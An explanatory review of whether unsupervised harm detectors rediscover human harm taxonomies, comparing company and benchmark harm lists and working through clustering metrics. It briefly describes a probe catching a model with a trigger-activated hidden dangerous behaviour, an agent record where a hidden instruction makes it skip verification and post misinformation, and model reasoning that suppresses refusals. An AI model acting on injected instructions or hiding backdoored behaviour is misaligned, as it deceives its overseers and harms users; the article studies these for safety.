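# Do unsupervised harm detectors rediscover human harm taxonomies?

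## What does it mean for a detector to rediscover a taxonomy?

A harm taxonomy is a written list that defines kinds of harmful content, commonly including fraud, hacking, hate and self-harm. AI companies use these lists to set policy, moderators use them to decide what to take down, and benchmark developers use them to collect test prompts and report results. Many companies also run a guard model, a classifier that checks prompts or responses against the list. An unsupervised detector looks for harm without a list or harm labels, by grouping similar texts or flagging unusual ones.

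Comparing a detector's groupings with a human taxonomy is a way to check the taxonomy. If an algorithm with no access to the taxonomy still sorts harmful text into fraud, hacking and self-harm, those categories presumably reflect something in the text and not just the habits of the people who wrote the policy. If the algorithm sorts the text differently, the taxonomy may lack a category, or the algorithm may have grouped the texts by something unrelated to harm.

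Take nine requests to a chatbot:

| | Asks for instructions | Uses a fictional frame | Expresses personal distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | How to copy a bank card | A scene in which a con man trains an apprentice | "I'm about to lose my flat. Could I fake a burglary claim?" |
| **Hacking** | How to get into a neighbour's router | A film script in which a crew shuts down a hospital network | "My ex has cut me off and I can't sleep. How do I open his email?" |
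| **Self-harm** | How to hide cuts from a parent | A poem in the voice of a girl who has stopped eating | "I don't see the point of going on" |

A policy groups these requests by row. An algorithm that compares wording may well group them by column. It is hard to call either grouping wrong, because a fraud investigator needs the rows, while someone deciding how the chatbot should reply (refuse, ask a question, offer a helpline number) would learn more from the columns. Yet no two requests are together in both groupings. The adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between groupings and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, is −0.33.

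Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argued that the objects in a dataset can usually be grouped into real categories in many ways, and that researchers have to decide which grouping matters because the data alone will not reveal it. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) gives the example of academic abstracts, which can be grouped by topic, methodology or dataset, depending on what the reader wants from them.

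Clusters found in harm data can match one preset category and mix several others. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) fixed six categories in advance (addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide), simulated conversations with four language models, and clustered the 51,693 replies that a classifier had labelled as making matters worse. One of the four top-level clusters, "eating disorder enablement", nearly coincides with the anorexia category, since 94.3% of it comes from anorexia conversations. The largest cluster, "emotional minimization", holds 35.1% of the harmful replies and mixes several categories, mainly psychosis (38.4% of the cluster), suicide (20.6%) and depression (17.0%).

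### How the methods work

Most of these methods start by turning text into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text as a point, like coordinates on a map, so that similar texts lie close together. The study of psychological risks used embeddings with 4,096 axes, compared with two on a paper map. Texts can lie close together because they share a topic, but also because they share a style, a language or anything else that makes them alike. Activations are lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a text, with one list for each layer of the network.

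The most common way to find groups of texts on the map is k-means. The analyst chooses a number k, and the algorithm places k centres on the map. It assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each resulting group is called a cluster. The algorithm returns k clusters whether or not the data contain k natural groups, so analysts often try several values of k and compare silhouette scores. A text's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other texts in its own cluster and b is its average distance to texts in the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 indicate tight, well-separated clusters, and scores near 0 indicate overlapping ones.

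A direction is a line through activation space along which some property increases. The simplest recipe is to average the activations of harmful texts, average those of harmless texts, and draw an arrow from the second average to the first. How far a new text lies along the arrow is its harmfulness score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe a striking use of this recipe. The target was a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switched on. An arrow between "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one.)

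A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each activation number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its accuracy depends a good deal on which property the researcher trains it to detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The activations followed the division into "my" and "your" stones more closely than the obvious human division by colour.

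A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained, without labels, to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activity, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures of 4,096 activation numbers, 16,384 available features and about 100 active features per text. The features start without names, so a person, or more often a language model, looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a name for it. For example, a well-known feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

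### Degrees of supervision

"Unsupervised" covers a range of arrangements. A classifier with full category labels is at the supervised end. For example, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 hazards of AILuminate, a public industry benchmark, into seven categories. Its classifier outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories that apply. Such a classifier cannot rediscover a taxonomy, because its developers built the taxonomy in.

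A weakly supervised detector learns from only coarse or noisy labels, such as a single safe or unsafe label for each text. In that example, people decide which texts count as harmful but not how to divide the harmful texts into types. If the detector still separates unsafe texts into fraud and self-harm, that division did not come from the labels.

Anomaly detection also avoids training on unsafe examples. It learns what normal data look like and flags whatever departs from them. Chen and colleagues clustered the SAE features of safe texts with k-means and scored each new text by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. They point out that this does not bias the detector toward any particular category of harm, but harmless text of an unfamiliar kind can also score as an anomaly. People still have to decide which texts are safe. The study's roughly 206,000 safe examples included the safe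 portions of the benchmarks that supplied the harmful test cases.

Without any labels, a detector can only group its inputs. Clio, a system built at Anthropic to study how people use its chatbot, works this way (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating its topic. The system embeds the summaries and clusters them with k-means, and a language model then titles each cluster. No one supplies a list of categories, and the stated aim is to find uses and risks that nobody thought to look for.

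### Where human categories get in

A method that uses no labels can still absorb much of a human taxonomy. The clearest example is *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which pooled prompts from five safety benchmarks, embedded them, ran k-means and concluded that the prompts naturally form six harm categories. The clusters are fairly distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.470, but that score doesn't measure how independent they are of human taxonomies.

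Researchers often build benchmarks by collecting prompts to fill the categories of a taxonomy, so clusters of those prompts will tend to resemble the categories. The same worry applies to the anorexia cluster in the study of psychological risks. GPT-5 wrote that study's 2,160 scenarios as variations on 18 real cases, three for each preset condition, and the researchers embedded every harmful reply together with the user's message. Some of the match therefore probably comes from the templates. Clio's validation also used data built from categories, and did so openly. The system recovered the categories of 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy, against 5% for guessing, but its developers had generated the conversations from those categories. The result is good evidence that the pipeline finds divisions that exist in the data, but no evidence about how real misuse divides.

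Clusters can also reflect where the data came from. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), k-means on a mixture of congressional bill summaries and senators' tweets produced clusters that were mostly bills or mostly tweets. After the researchers removed source information from the embeddings, the clusters mixed bills with tweets but were still grouped by subject, such as immigration. Bennion and colleagues' benchmarks also differ in source and style. Two of them, GretelAI and WildGuardMix, have median prompt lengths above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. GretelAI is also the one that concentrates on privacy, and WildGuardMix the one that concentrates on self-harm. A "privacy" cluster might therefore partly reflect how GretelAI's prompts are written, and Bennion and colleagues treat length as a possible confound.

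The number of clusters also depends partly on the researchers' choices. Bennion and colleagues set their maximum at 15 with reference to Aegis 2.0, an existing taxonomy with 12 core categories. Five clusters scored best on one standard criterion and six on the silhouette score. They chose six, partly because Aegis had led them to expect more clusters. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) clustered 100,000 user queries, starting from seven categories, a number taken from earlier work, and stopping at ten, where the separation was best. The ten clusters then became the taxonomy of a new benchmark, so finding those categories again by clustering that benchmark would be circular. SAEs involve a similar choice, the number of features. Barez and colleagues explain that a feature that responds to "bank" in a small SAE may split into investment banks and river banks in a larger one, so the fineness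 of the categories depends partly on the size chosen for the SAE.

Human categories probably enter the results most easily when clusters are named. Bennion and colleagues gave GPT-4 four prompts from each cluster and the Aegis categories as possible labels. GPT-4 chose labels such as "Suicide and Self Harm" and "Criminal Planning", and never chose "Other", though it could have. The list had no label for fictional framings, so a cluster of them could not have been named as such. In the study of psychological risks, GPT-5-mini was free to invent names but was given the mix of preset conditions in each cluster. It gave three of the 15 subclusters the same title, "Minimizing Emotional Distress".

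Even when a language model can choose any name for a cluster, its choice may not be independent of published harm taxonomies. Models trained on web text have very likely absorbed those taxonomies, including the models that summarize conversations before clustering. For example, when Clio's model summarizes the topic of a conversation, it may mention fraud but omit the fictional context. It is hard to say how much this matters, because researchers cannot easily train a comparable model on web text that excludes harm policies.

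### Three claims

When someone reports that a model or detector "has" a human harm category, they may mean that the category is readable, that it is dominant, or that people recognise it in what the method found.

A category is readable if a trained probe can recover it from activations. This is the weakest of the claims. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the researcher must choose the property before training the probe. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that a probe can learn from irrelevant patterns that happen to correlate with the labels, so the choice of labels may explain some of its accuracy. The usual safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A large difference shows that the information is present, but not that the category is special.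 With enough examples like the nine requests above, probes for the rows and for the columns might both succeed, so readability cannot be used to choose between the two sortings.

A category is dominant if a method that hasn't been given the category still divides the data mainly by it. A readable category can be far from dominant. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) used k-means to test whether the weights of probes for narrow kinds of harm would cluster into the broader human categories. The average adjusted Rand index across 32 layers was about 0.0003, and the best layer reached 0.072. This result is for probes, and the prompts might still group differently. A category can also be real without being dominant. In Hennig's example of an attitude survey, men and women are meaningful categories, but their answers may not form separate clusters.

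A category is recognised if the method first produces an unnamed grouping, called an emergent category, and people then see in it something they know. The grouping can be small and need not be the main division of the data, so a category can be recognised without being dominant. This test is only informative if people can also say that they recognise nothing. In *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024), reviewers could answer "None" if they could not name a cluster, and some of the clusters they saw were random. They answered "None" more often for random clusters and for clusters from two older methods than for clusters made with a language model. GPT-4 with the Aegis list in its prompt was not given a comparable test.

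Dominance and recognition count as rediscovery because the grouping comes before the human label, but readability does not because it starts with the label.

However, a cluster for which every reviewer answers "None" might be noise, or it might be a kind of harm that nobody has yet put into words. Barez and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. *Clustering* (2022) observes that when a clustering disappoints, either the clustering or the expectation may need adjusting. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) suggests that a clustering that departs from the known classes could be of more scientific interest than one that reproduces them.

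## Where do human harm categories come from, and do they agree?

There is no single human harm taxonomy for a detector to rediscover. *SalamahBench*, an Arabic safety benchmark (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), notes that research groups often adopt their own lists and that the field has no full consensus on how to define the categories. A cluster that matches nothing in one list may therefore match a category in another. The differences are easier to understand if we know who wrote each list and what decisions they needed it for.

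### Who wrote the lists, and for what

The nearest thing to a standard comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its benchmark paper, *AILuminate*, lists 12 hazards. Three are kinds of crime (violent, nonviolent and sex-related), and the others are hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, specialised advice, sexual content, the sexual exploitation of children, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. People from several fields developed the benchmark in an open process to give chat systems "safety grades", according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so the benchmark leaves out hazards that need a longer context, such as bias, as MLCommons notes in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* If a detector found a cluster of subtly biased replies, the cluster would match no AILuminate category, but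 only because of the test format and not because MLCommons judged bias harmless.

Developers use guard models to decide quickly whether to let a message through. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, uses the 12 AILuminate hazards and adds two more, elections and the abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a chatbot run programs). *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026), an audit of 17 published frameworks, includes Llama Guard's definitions.

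Usage policies set out what customers may do and when a company may cut them off. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, have five headings: protect people, respect privacy, keep young people safe, empower people, and training and developing models. The last bars customers from using OpenAI's models to train rivals. OpenAI's stated reason is that capabilities can carry over without the safeguards, which is a safety concern, but AILuminate has no comparable hazard. The changelog also shows how much OpenAI's business at the time shaped the list. Its oldest entry, from February 2021, is about "Tweet and Instagram generators". In 2022 OpenAI reorganised the rules by type of application, and a year later it merged them into a single set.

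Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has 15 universal prohibitions. (ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a third-party tracker, dates the current version to November 12, 2026.) Anthropic and OpenAI ban many of the same things, including weapons development, fraud, hacking and election interference, but they group them differently. One Anthropic heading, on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, covers the promotion of suicide, eating disorders, harassment, intimate images shared without consent, animal cruelty and sustained abuse of Anthropic's own models. A detector that separated self-harm from harassment would match the bullet points under this heading but not the heading itself. The companies also differ on sexual content. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content, including erotic chats. OpenAI's policy prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything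 that sexualises children, but has no entry for adult sexual content as such.

The lists behind the tools that online platforms use to moderate posts are much shorter. Perspective API, a comment-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, has six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. A polite message that tricks a pensioner into sending money would fit none of the six. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has four categories (hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm) and also has none for fraud.

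The MIT AI Risk Repository is at the other extreme. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, which the MIT team built to give researchers, auditors and policymakers a shared vocabulary. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain, exposure to toxic content, includes hate speech, violence, illegal acts, child sexual abuse material and pornography, and so covers about half of AILuminate. Other subdomains include environmental harm, governance failure and competitive races between developers. These risks do not occur inside a conversation, so a method that reads chat messages could at most find people talking about them. This affects any comparison that uses MIT's list as a benchmark, including one study of a taxonomy drawn from Reddit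 posts.

Even lists of AI risks with the same broad aim overlap less than one might expect. *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024) reports that, according to Slattery, the average framework mentioned just 34% of the 23 risk subdomains then in the repository.

### What the lists sort by

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a post that wrongly tells voters their polling station has closed. Llama Guard classifies this by topic, under elections. Anthropic would place it under undermining democratic processes. MIT's list divides such posts by intent. False information that an AI system spreads inadvertently belongs to the misinformation domain, while a deliberate campaign belongs to the domain of malicious actors. The same post could fall into either domain, so an algorithm that compares only the words could not reproduce MIT's division.

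Many AILuminate categories are kinds of legal offence. AI Alliance, an industry group, says the taxonomy concentrates on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions. Other categories depend on the victim. OpenAI's heading on young people covers sexual abuse, unhealthy dieting, dangerous challenges and the sale of age-restricted goods, which share little vocabulary. An embedding would probably place a teenager's question about extreme dieting close to an adult's question about the same diet and far from a question about buying vodka.

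Some lists also sort by severity. OpenAI's moderation tool separates hate from hate that includes threats, and violence from graphic violence. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of images with related requests and replies, combines 15 harm categories with a five-level scale from "safe core" to "unsafe core". For requests and replies, the researchers derived the levels from the combined verdicts of three guard models. A request or reply reaches either end of the scale only when all three models agree, so the scale may measure how obvious a harm is as much as how serious it is.

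Work on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or a browser, raises a deeper objection to flat lists. In *ATBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 recorded agent tasks, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that flat taxonomies mix concepts from different levels, so their labels overlap. They instead label each unsafe record by where the risk came from (8 categories), what the agent did wrong (14) and what harm followed (10). In one of their examples, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a check and post an unverified social media summary to Discord. "Prompt injection", "skipped verification" and "misinformation" would all be reasonable labels for that record. With a flat list, an annotator would have to choose one, whereas ATBench records the source, the failure and the harm. A cluster of such records could match one of these three sets of categories very well and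 the other two hardly at all.

The role of a sentence can matter more than its subject. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels sentences from the reasoning that models write before they answer. Its 16 labels describe what a sentence contributes, such as suppressing a refusal, breaking a harmful task into steps or noting a risk. A warning that an activity is illegal counts as "risk acknowledgement" if the model goes on to refuse, and as "performative safety" if it goes on to help. Embedding the warning on its own would produce the same vector in both cases.

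### Categories that the text cannot settle

Defamation, intellectual property and specialised advice are difficult for a different reason. Whether a text belongs in these categories can depend on facts outside the text. Llama Guard defines defamation as a response that is both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. The sentence "The treasurer stole from the club" can meet that definition only if the treasurer is alive and did not steal. The same page of a novel may be an infringement, a licensed copy or out of copyright. Rules on specialised advice often depend on whether a qualified person is involved. OpenAI bars tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic allows legal, medical and financial recommendations if a qualified person reviews them and the recipient knows that AI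 produced them. The same paragraph about insulin doses could therefore comply in one app and break the rules in another.

An unsupervised method may well group texts about lawsuits, song lyrics or medication. It would then have found topics related to these harm categories, but identifying the violations would require facts from outside the text.

People who write harm lists also disagree about where to put the three categories. The seven-category classifier from the previous section arranges them in yet another way. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They wanted a guard small enough to run without a graphics processor.

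| | Defamation | Intellectual property | Specialised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AILuminate, Llama Guard** | Own category | Own category | Own category |
| **OpenAI** | With threats, intimidation and harassment | With hacking and damage to property | Barred without appropriate involvement of a licensed professional |
| **Anthropic** | No entry of its own; false information about a person falls under disinformation | Under illegal activity, with drugs and trafficking | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure |
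| **da Cruz Filho and colleagues** | With hate | With privacy | With other harmful advice |

Defamation can reasonably be grouped with harassment, because it targets a person, or with disinformation, because it is false. If a clustering method put defamation next to either of them, the result would match some professionals' groupings but not others'.

### Whose words, and whose situation

Egal and Taskin looked for a gap that the lists might share. They coded what each published definition describes for 174 categories from nine deployed safety systems and eight child-focused or research frameworks. Of these definitions, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation. The other 30 were too vague to code, mostly because two frameworks, WildGuard and Safe-Child-LLM, give only category names.

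In ten of the 15 user-situation categories, the AI system is the source of the harm, for example by fostering emotional dependence. One is about users who may harm themselves, two are about privacy, and two do not name a source. None covers ongoing harm to the user by another person. Many of the lists include child abuse, but as something a model must not encourage or a user must not plan. KORA, a child-safety benchmark that more than 30 experts helped to develop, has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability". But its definition covers content that excuses or romanticises such conditions, so a child who mentions being hit at home still fits no category.

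Egal and Taskin wrote five short conversations in which a child hints at harm, and tested each on six consumer chatbots. In one, the child asks for help with a paragraph on photosynthesis and adds, "was outside til 1, mums bf was in a mood again". Five chatbots offered some sympathy and returned to the homework. The sixth, Grok, only corrected the number of sentences. Across the 30 conversations, no chatbot asked the kind of open follow-up question that child interviewers recommend. All six did respond to the danger in a more explicit case, in which the child reports that a friend's father pulls her hair and asks how to keep their conversations secret.

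This test is small and cannot show that the missing category caused the weak replies. A chatbot could handle such a hint well without a label for it. The coding also involves judgement. The audit counts the self-harm category in NVIDIA's Aegis taxonomy as one about output, although it includes "expressions of self-harm intent", which would often come from the user. Recoding it would change the totals slightly but leave the main gap, since self-harm is not something another person does to the user.

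The audit is useful for the comparison with unsupervised detectors because it identifies a missing category before any algorithm has run. Messages in which people disclose abuse presumably share some wording and might form a cluster, but a researcher would find no good label for it in the usual lists. However, the cluster is unlikely to appear in benchmarks built to fill existing categories, because they will rarely contain messages that fit none of those categories.

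### Merging the lists

One response to this variety is a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues built theirs by hand. They merged hazards when there was too little public training data for a separate category, as with child sexual exploitation and weapons, or when they judged that two hazards share features a classifier could detect. They combined violence and weapons into "physical harm", and privacy and intellectual property into a category for information that should not leak.

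They call the mapping back to AILuminate "lossy". If their classifier labels a text as leaked information, the mapping returns both privacy and intellectual property without indicating which applies. Two of their seven categories also cover more than AILuminate does, and one of these includes confidential corporate information. They chose what to omit based on their own circumstances. For example, they dropped code-interpreter abuse because their system does not run code.

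Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) drew up their own list of 11 harm categories for *BELLS-O*, a benchmark that compares 33 moderation systems. They took most of the categories from a systematic review of existing taxonomies. They rejected some taxonomies as too detailed, with more than 50 categories, and others as incomplete. Some were uneven, with several categories for cyberattacks but only one covering assault, drug offences and harassment. They also wanted to cover the risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so they included separate categories for weapons of mass destruction, cyber offences and harmful manipulation.

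The MIT AI Risk Initiative also merges frameworks by hand. According to its *Repository Updates* (2024), a risk that fits several subdomains goes into the most appropriate one, and the core team discusses unclear cases. As a result, the repository doesn't show some of the overlap between subdomains.

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm instead. The researchers wanted to write more supportive refusals for people in crisis, and needed common categories for prompts from many sources. They collected the category labels of 16 benchmarks and three well-known taxonomies, and turned each label into an embedding. They then used UMAP to reduce the number of dimensions while keeping similar labels close together, and HDBSCAN to find dense regions, leaving isolated labels unassigned. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN does not need a preset number of clusters, but its settings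 affect how many it finds. The researchers tried 672 combinations of settings and aimed for roughly 15 to 20 clusters, guided by the size of earlier taxonomies. The final number, 17, is therefore partly a human choice.

Some of the 17 clusters look like familiar categories, including suicide and self-harm, weapons, privacy, and malware and cybercrime. Sexual crimes and other sexual content formed separate clusters, as in AILuminate. Three clusters, named "Harm", "Illegal" and "Crimes (General)", seem to collect vague labels rather than a particular kind of harm. Neither defamation nor intellectual property has its own cluster. The method is a reasonable way to find categories that many lists share, but a category that appears in only a few lists could not have formed a cluster, because the final settings required at least seven labels for each one.

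The algorithm also worked from labels without their definitions, and clustering by name alone would put the wrong categories together. In the definitions that Egal and Taskin reproduce, OpenAI's moderation tool applies "harassment" to harassing language towards any target. Google's Gemini filters use the same word for harmful comments about identity or protected attributes, which would count as hate in most other lists. Gemini's "hate speech" covers rude, disrespectful or profane content, which is close to Perspective API's "toxicity".

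### How often guard models and people agree

Guard models can disagree about what is unsafe even when they use the same list of categories. Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 share a list, but when Li and colleagues ran both on ATBench, the older model caught 3.8% of the unsafe records and the newer one 30.9%. ShieldAgent, a guard designed for agents, caught 81.4%, although only 58% of its flags were correct. Meta built Llama Guard for conversations, so these figures probably exaggerate how much the models would differ on ordinary chat. Still, Wang and colleagues also found substantial disagreement when they gave three guard models the same requests and replies, and they built their five-level scale partly to make use of that disagreement.

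Agreement is much higher on easy cases. Waibl and colleagues kept only clearly harmful or clearly harmless prompts in their moderation data, and the top systems detected 93–96% of the harmful items. Naming the type of harm is harder than detecting it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested candidate guards against benchmark labels in their seven categories, and the best, Llama Guard 3, had a macro-F1 of 0.517. F1 combines the share of true cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over categories, and a perfect score is 1. On ATBench, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had an F1 of 76.7% when classifying records as safe or unsafe. It identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of unsafe records, the resulting harm in 30.2% and the type of failure in 13.5%.

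The same pattern appears when people check labels. Human reviewers of ATBench changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on five of its 1,000 records, but made 165 corrections to the finer categories, spread over 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe records. This suggests that the finer categories are much easier to get wrong, although it does not directly measure disagreement between people, because the reviewers were correcting labels from an automated pipeline.

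Wang and colleagues asked annotators which of two items was riskier. When the items were one level apart on the five-level severity scale, annotators chose the expected item 61.8% of the time and called a tie 22.4% of the time. When the items were at least two levels apart, they chose the expected one 80.2% of the time. People can evidently rank harms when the difference in severity is large, but they have more trouble telling neighbouring levels apart.

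HarmThoughts provides the most direct figures on human categories. Kakkar and colleagues screened 12 candidate annotators, kept eight, and divided them into two groups of four that labelled 691 sentences in total. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the observed rate of agreement between annotators and C is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement were 10%, two annotators would have chosen the same label for about 77% of sentences in the first group and 82% in the second.

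This is good agreement for this kind of work, but it still limits how closely any detector can match every annotator. A detector that copied one annotator perfectly would differ from another on about a fifth of the sentences. Kakkar and colleagues settled the disagreements through joint review and a majority vote, and a detector could in principle match those final labels more closely than a single annotator did. But where the vote was close, a mismatch is only weak evidence that the detector is wrong.

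## How is the match between two sets of categories measured?

Kappa works for annotators because they choose from the same list of labels. A clustering algorithm returns groups without labels, so scores for clusters are based on which texts are grouped together. Several such scores are common, and the same result can look much better on one than on another.

Suppose people have labelled 90 prompts, 30 as self-harm, 30 as fraud and 30 as hacking. An algorithm that hasn't seen the labels sorts the prompts into three clusters:

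| | Self-harm | Fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cluster A** | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cluster B** | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Cluster C** | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The algorithm has found self-harm exactly, but it has not separated fraud from hacking at all, because B and C each contain equal numbers of both.

### Purity and the adjusted Rand index

Purity is the share of prompts that belong to the most common human category in their cluster. All 30 prompts in A do, as do 20 of the 40 in B and 10 of the 20 in C, so purity is (30 + 20 + 10) / 90 = 0.67. Purity can be high even when the clusters match the human categories poorly. If 80% of the prompts were about fraud, even random clusters would have a purity of at least 0.8. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and it reaches 1 when every prompt has its own cluster.

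The Rand index looks at pairs of prompts. The labels and the clusters agree about a pair if both put the two prompts together or both keep them apart. The 90 prompts form 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs:

- The human labels put 3 × 435 = 1,305 pairs together.
- The clusters put 435 + 780 + 190 = 1,405 pairs together.
- Both put 905 pairs together: 435 in A, 190 + 190 in B, and 45 + 45 in C.
- Both keep 4,005 − 1,305 − 1,405 + 905 = 2,200 pairs apart.

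The Rand index is (905 + 2,200) / 4,005 = 0.775. Much of this agreement would occur by chance. The labels put 32.6% of pairs together and the clusters 35.1%, so if the two were unrelated, they would still agree on about 0.326 × 0.351 + 0.674 × 0.649 = 0.552 of the pairs. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this with the same formula as kappa:

ARI = (0.775 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.50

The ARI for the whole dataset is 0.50, but all of the agreement beyond chance comes from self-harm. For the 60 fraud and hacking prompts alone, the ARI is −0.02. Because agreement can differ this much between categories, it is worth calculating the score for pairs of categories as well as for the whole dataset.

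The ARI's correction for chance assumes that random clusters would have the same sizes as the real ones. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, a 2017 paper, works out alternatives, such as fixing only the number of clusters. Each gives a different expected agreement, and so a different ARI for the same data.

### Mutual information, homogeneity and completeness

Another family of scores measures how much knowing a prompt's cluster reduces uncertainty about its human category. These scores measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. (If the categories have shares p, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p.) With three equal categories, the entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. No uncertainty remains for prompts in cluster A. Each of the 60 prompts in B and C is equally likely to be fraud or hacking, so one bit remains. The average remaining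 uncertainty over all 90 prompts is therefore 60/90 × 1 = 0.667 bits. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

The remaining scores put the 0.918 bits on a scale that ends at 1:

- **Homogeneity** divides by the entropy of the human categories: 0.918 / 1.585 = 0.58. It is 1 if no cluster mixes categories.
- **Completeness** divides by the entropy of the clusters: 0.918 / 1.530 = 0.60. It is 1 if every category stays in a single cluster.
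- **Normalised mutual information (NMI)**, in a common version, divides by the average of the two entropies: 0.918 / 1.558 = 0.59.
- **Adjusted mutual information (AMI)** first subtracts the amount expected by chance, about 0.03 bits here, from both parts of that fraction. The result is 0.58.

### Splits and merges

The scores differ most when an algorithm's categories are broader or narrower than those in the human list. The table compares the example with three other ways to cluster the same 90 prompts.

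| | Purity | Homogeneity | Completeness | NMI | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The example above** | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| **Fraud and hacking merged into one cluster** | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| **Each category split into two equal clusters** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| **Every prompt in its own cluster** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |

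Merging human categories lowers homogeneity, and splitting them lowers completeness. ARI penalises the merge and the split almost equally, but only the merge fails to rediscover a human distinction. The split keeps all the human distinctions and adds new ones, which might be meaningful (such as separating suicide from eating disorders) or arbitrary. These scores can't show which, so someone has to read the prompts.

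The last row shows a problem with NMI, which gives 0.39 to a clustering that groups nothing. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, explain that NMI has no fixed value for chance agreement. They also warn that picking the clustering most similar to a reference is likely to favour one with many clusters.

The problem can be large in practice. Karbasi, Karbasi and Pottie (2026), in *Embedding-Based Educational Taxonomies*, clustered school maths questions and compared the clusters with an existing list of skills. On their smaller dataset, with 638 questions and 68 skills, the best NMI was 0.66, using 150 clusters that averaged about four questions each, but the best AMI at any setting was only 0.37. Their larger dataset, with 32,792 questions and 162 skills, shows the effect of splitting a skill across clusters. At 300 clusters, purity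 was 0.89 and homogeneity was 0.93, but the cluster with the most questions from a given skill held, on average, only 41% of that skill's questions.

Romano and colleagues recommend ARI when the human categories are large and similar in size, and AMI when sizes are uneven and some categories are small. Harm categories will often be uneven in size. In a dataset with 900 fraud prompts and 10 weapons prompts, the fraud prompts form 404,550 pairs and the weapons prompts form 45. An algorithm could scatter the weapons prompts across all its clusters with almost no effect on the ARI, even if weapons mattered most.

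### Why compact clusters are not evidence of agreement

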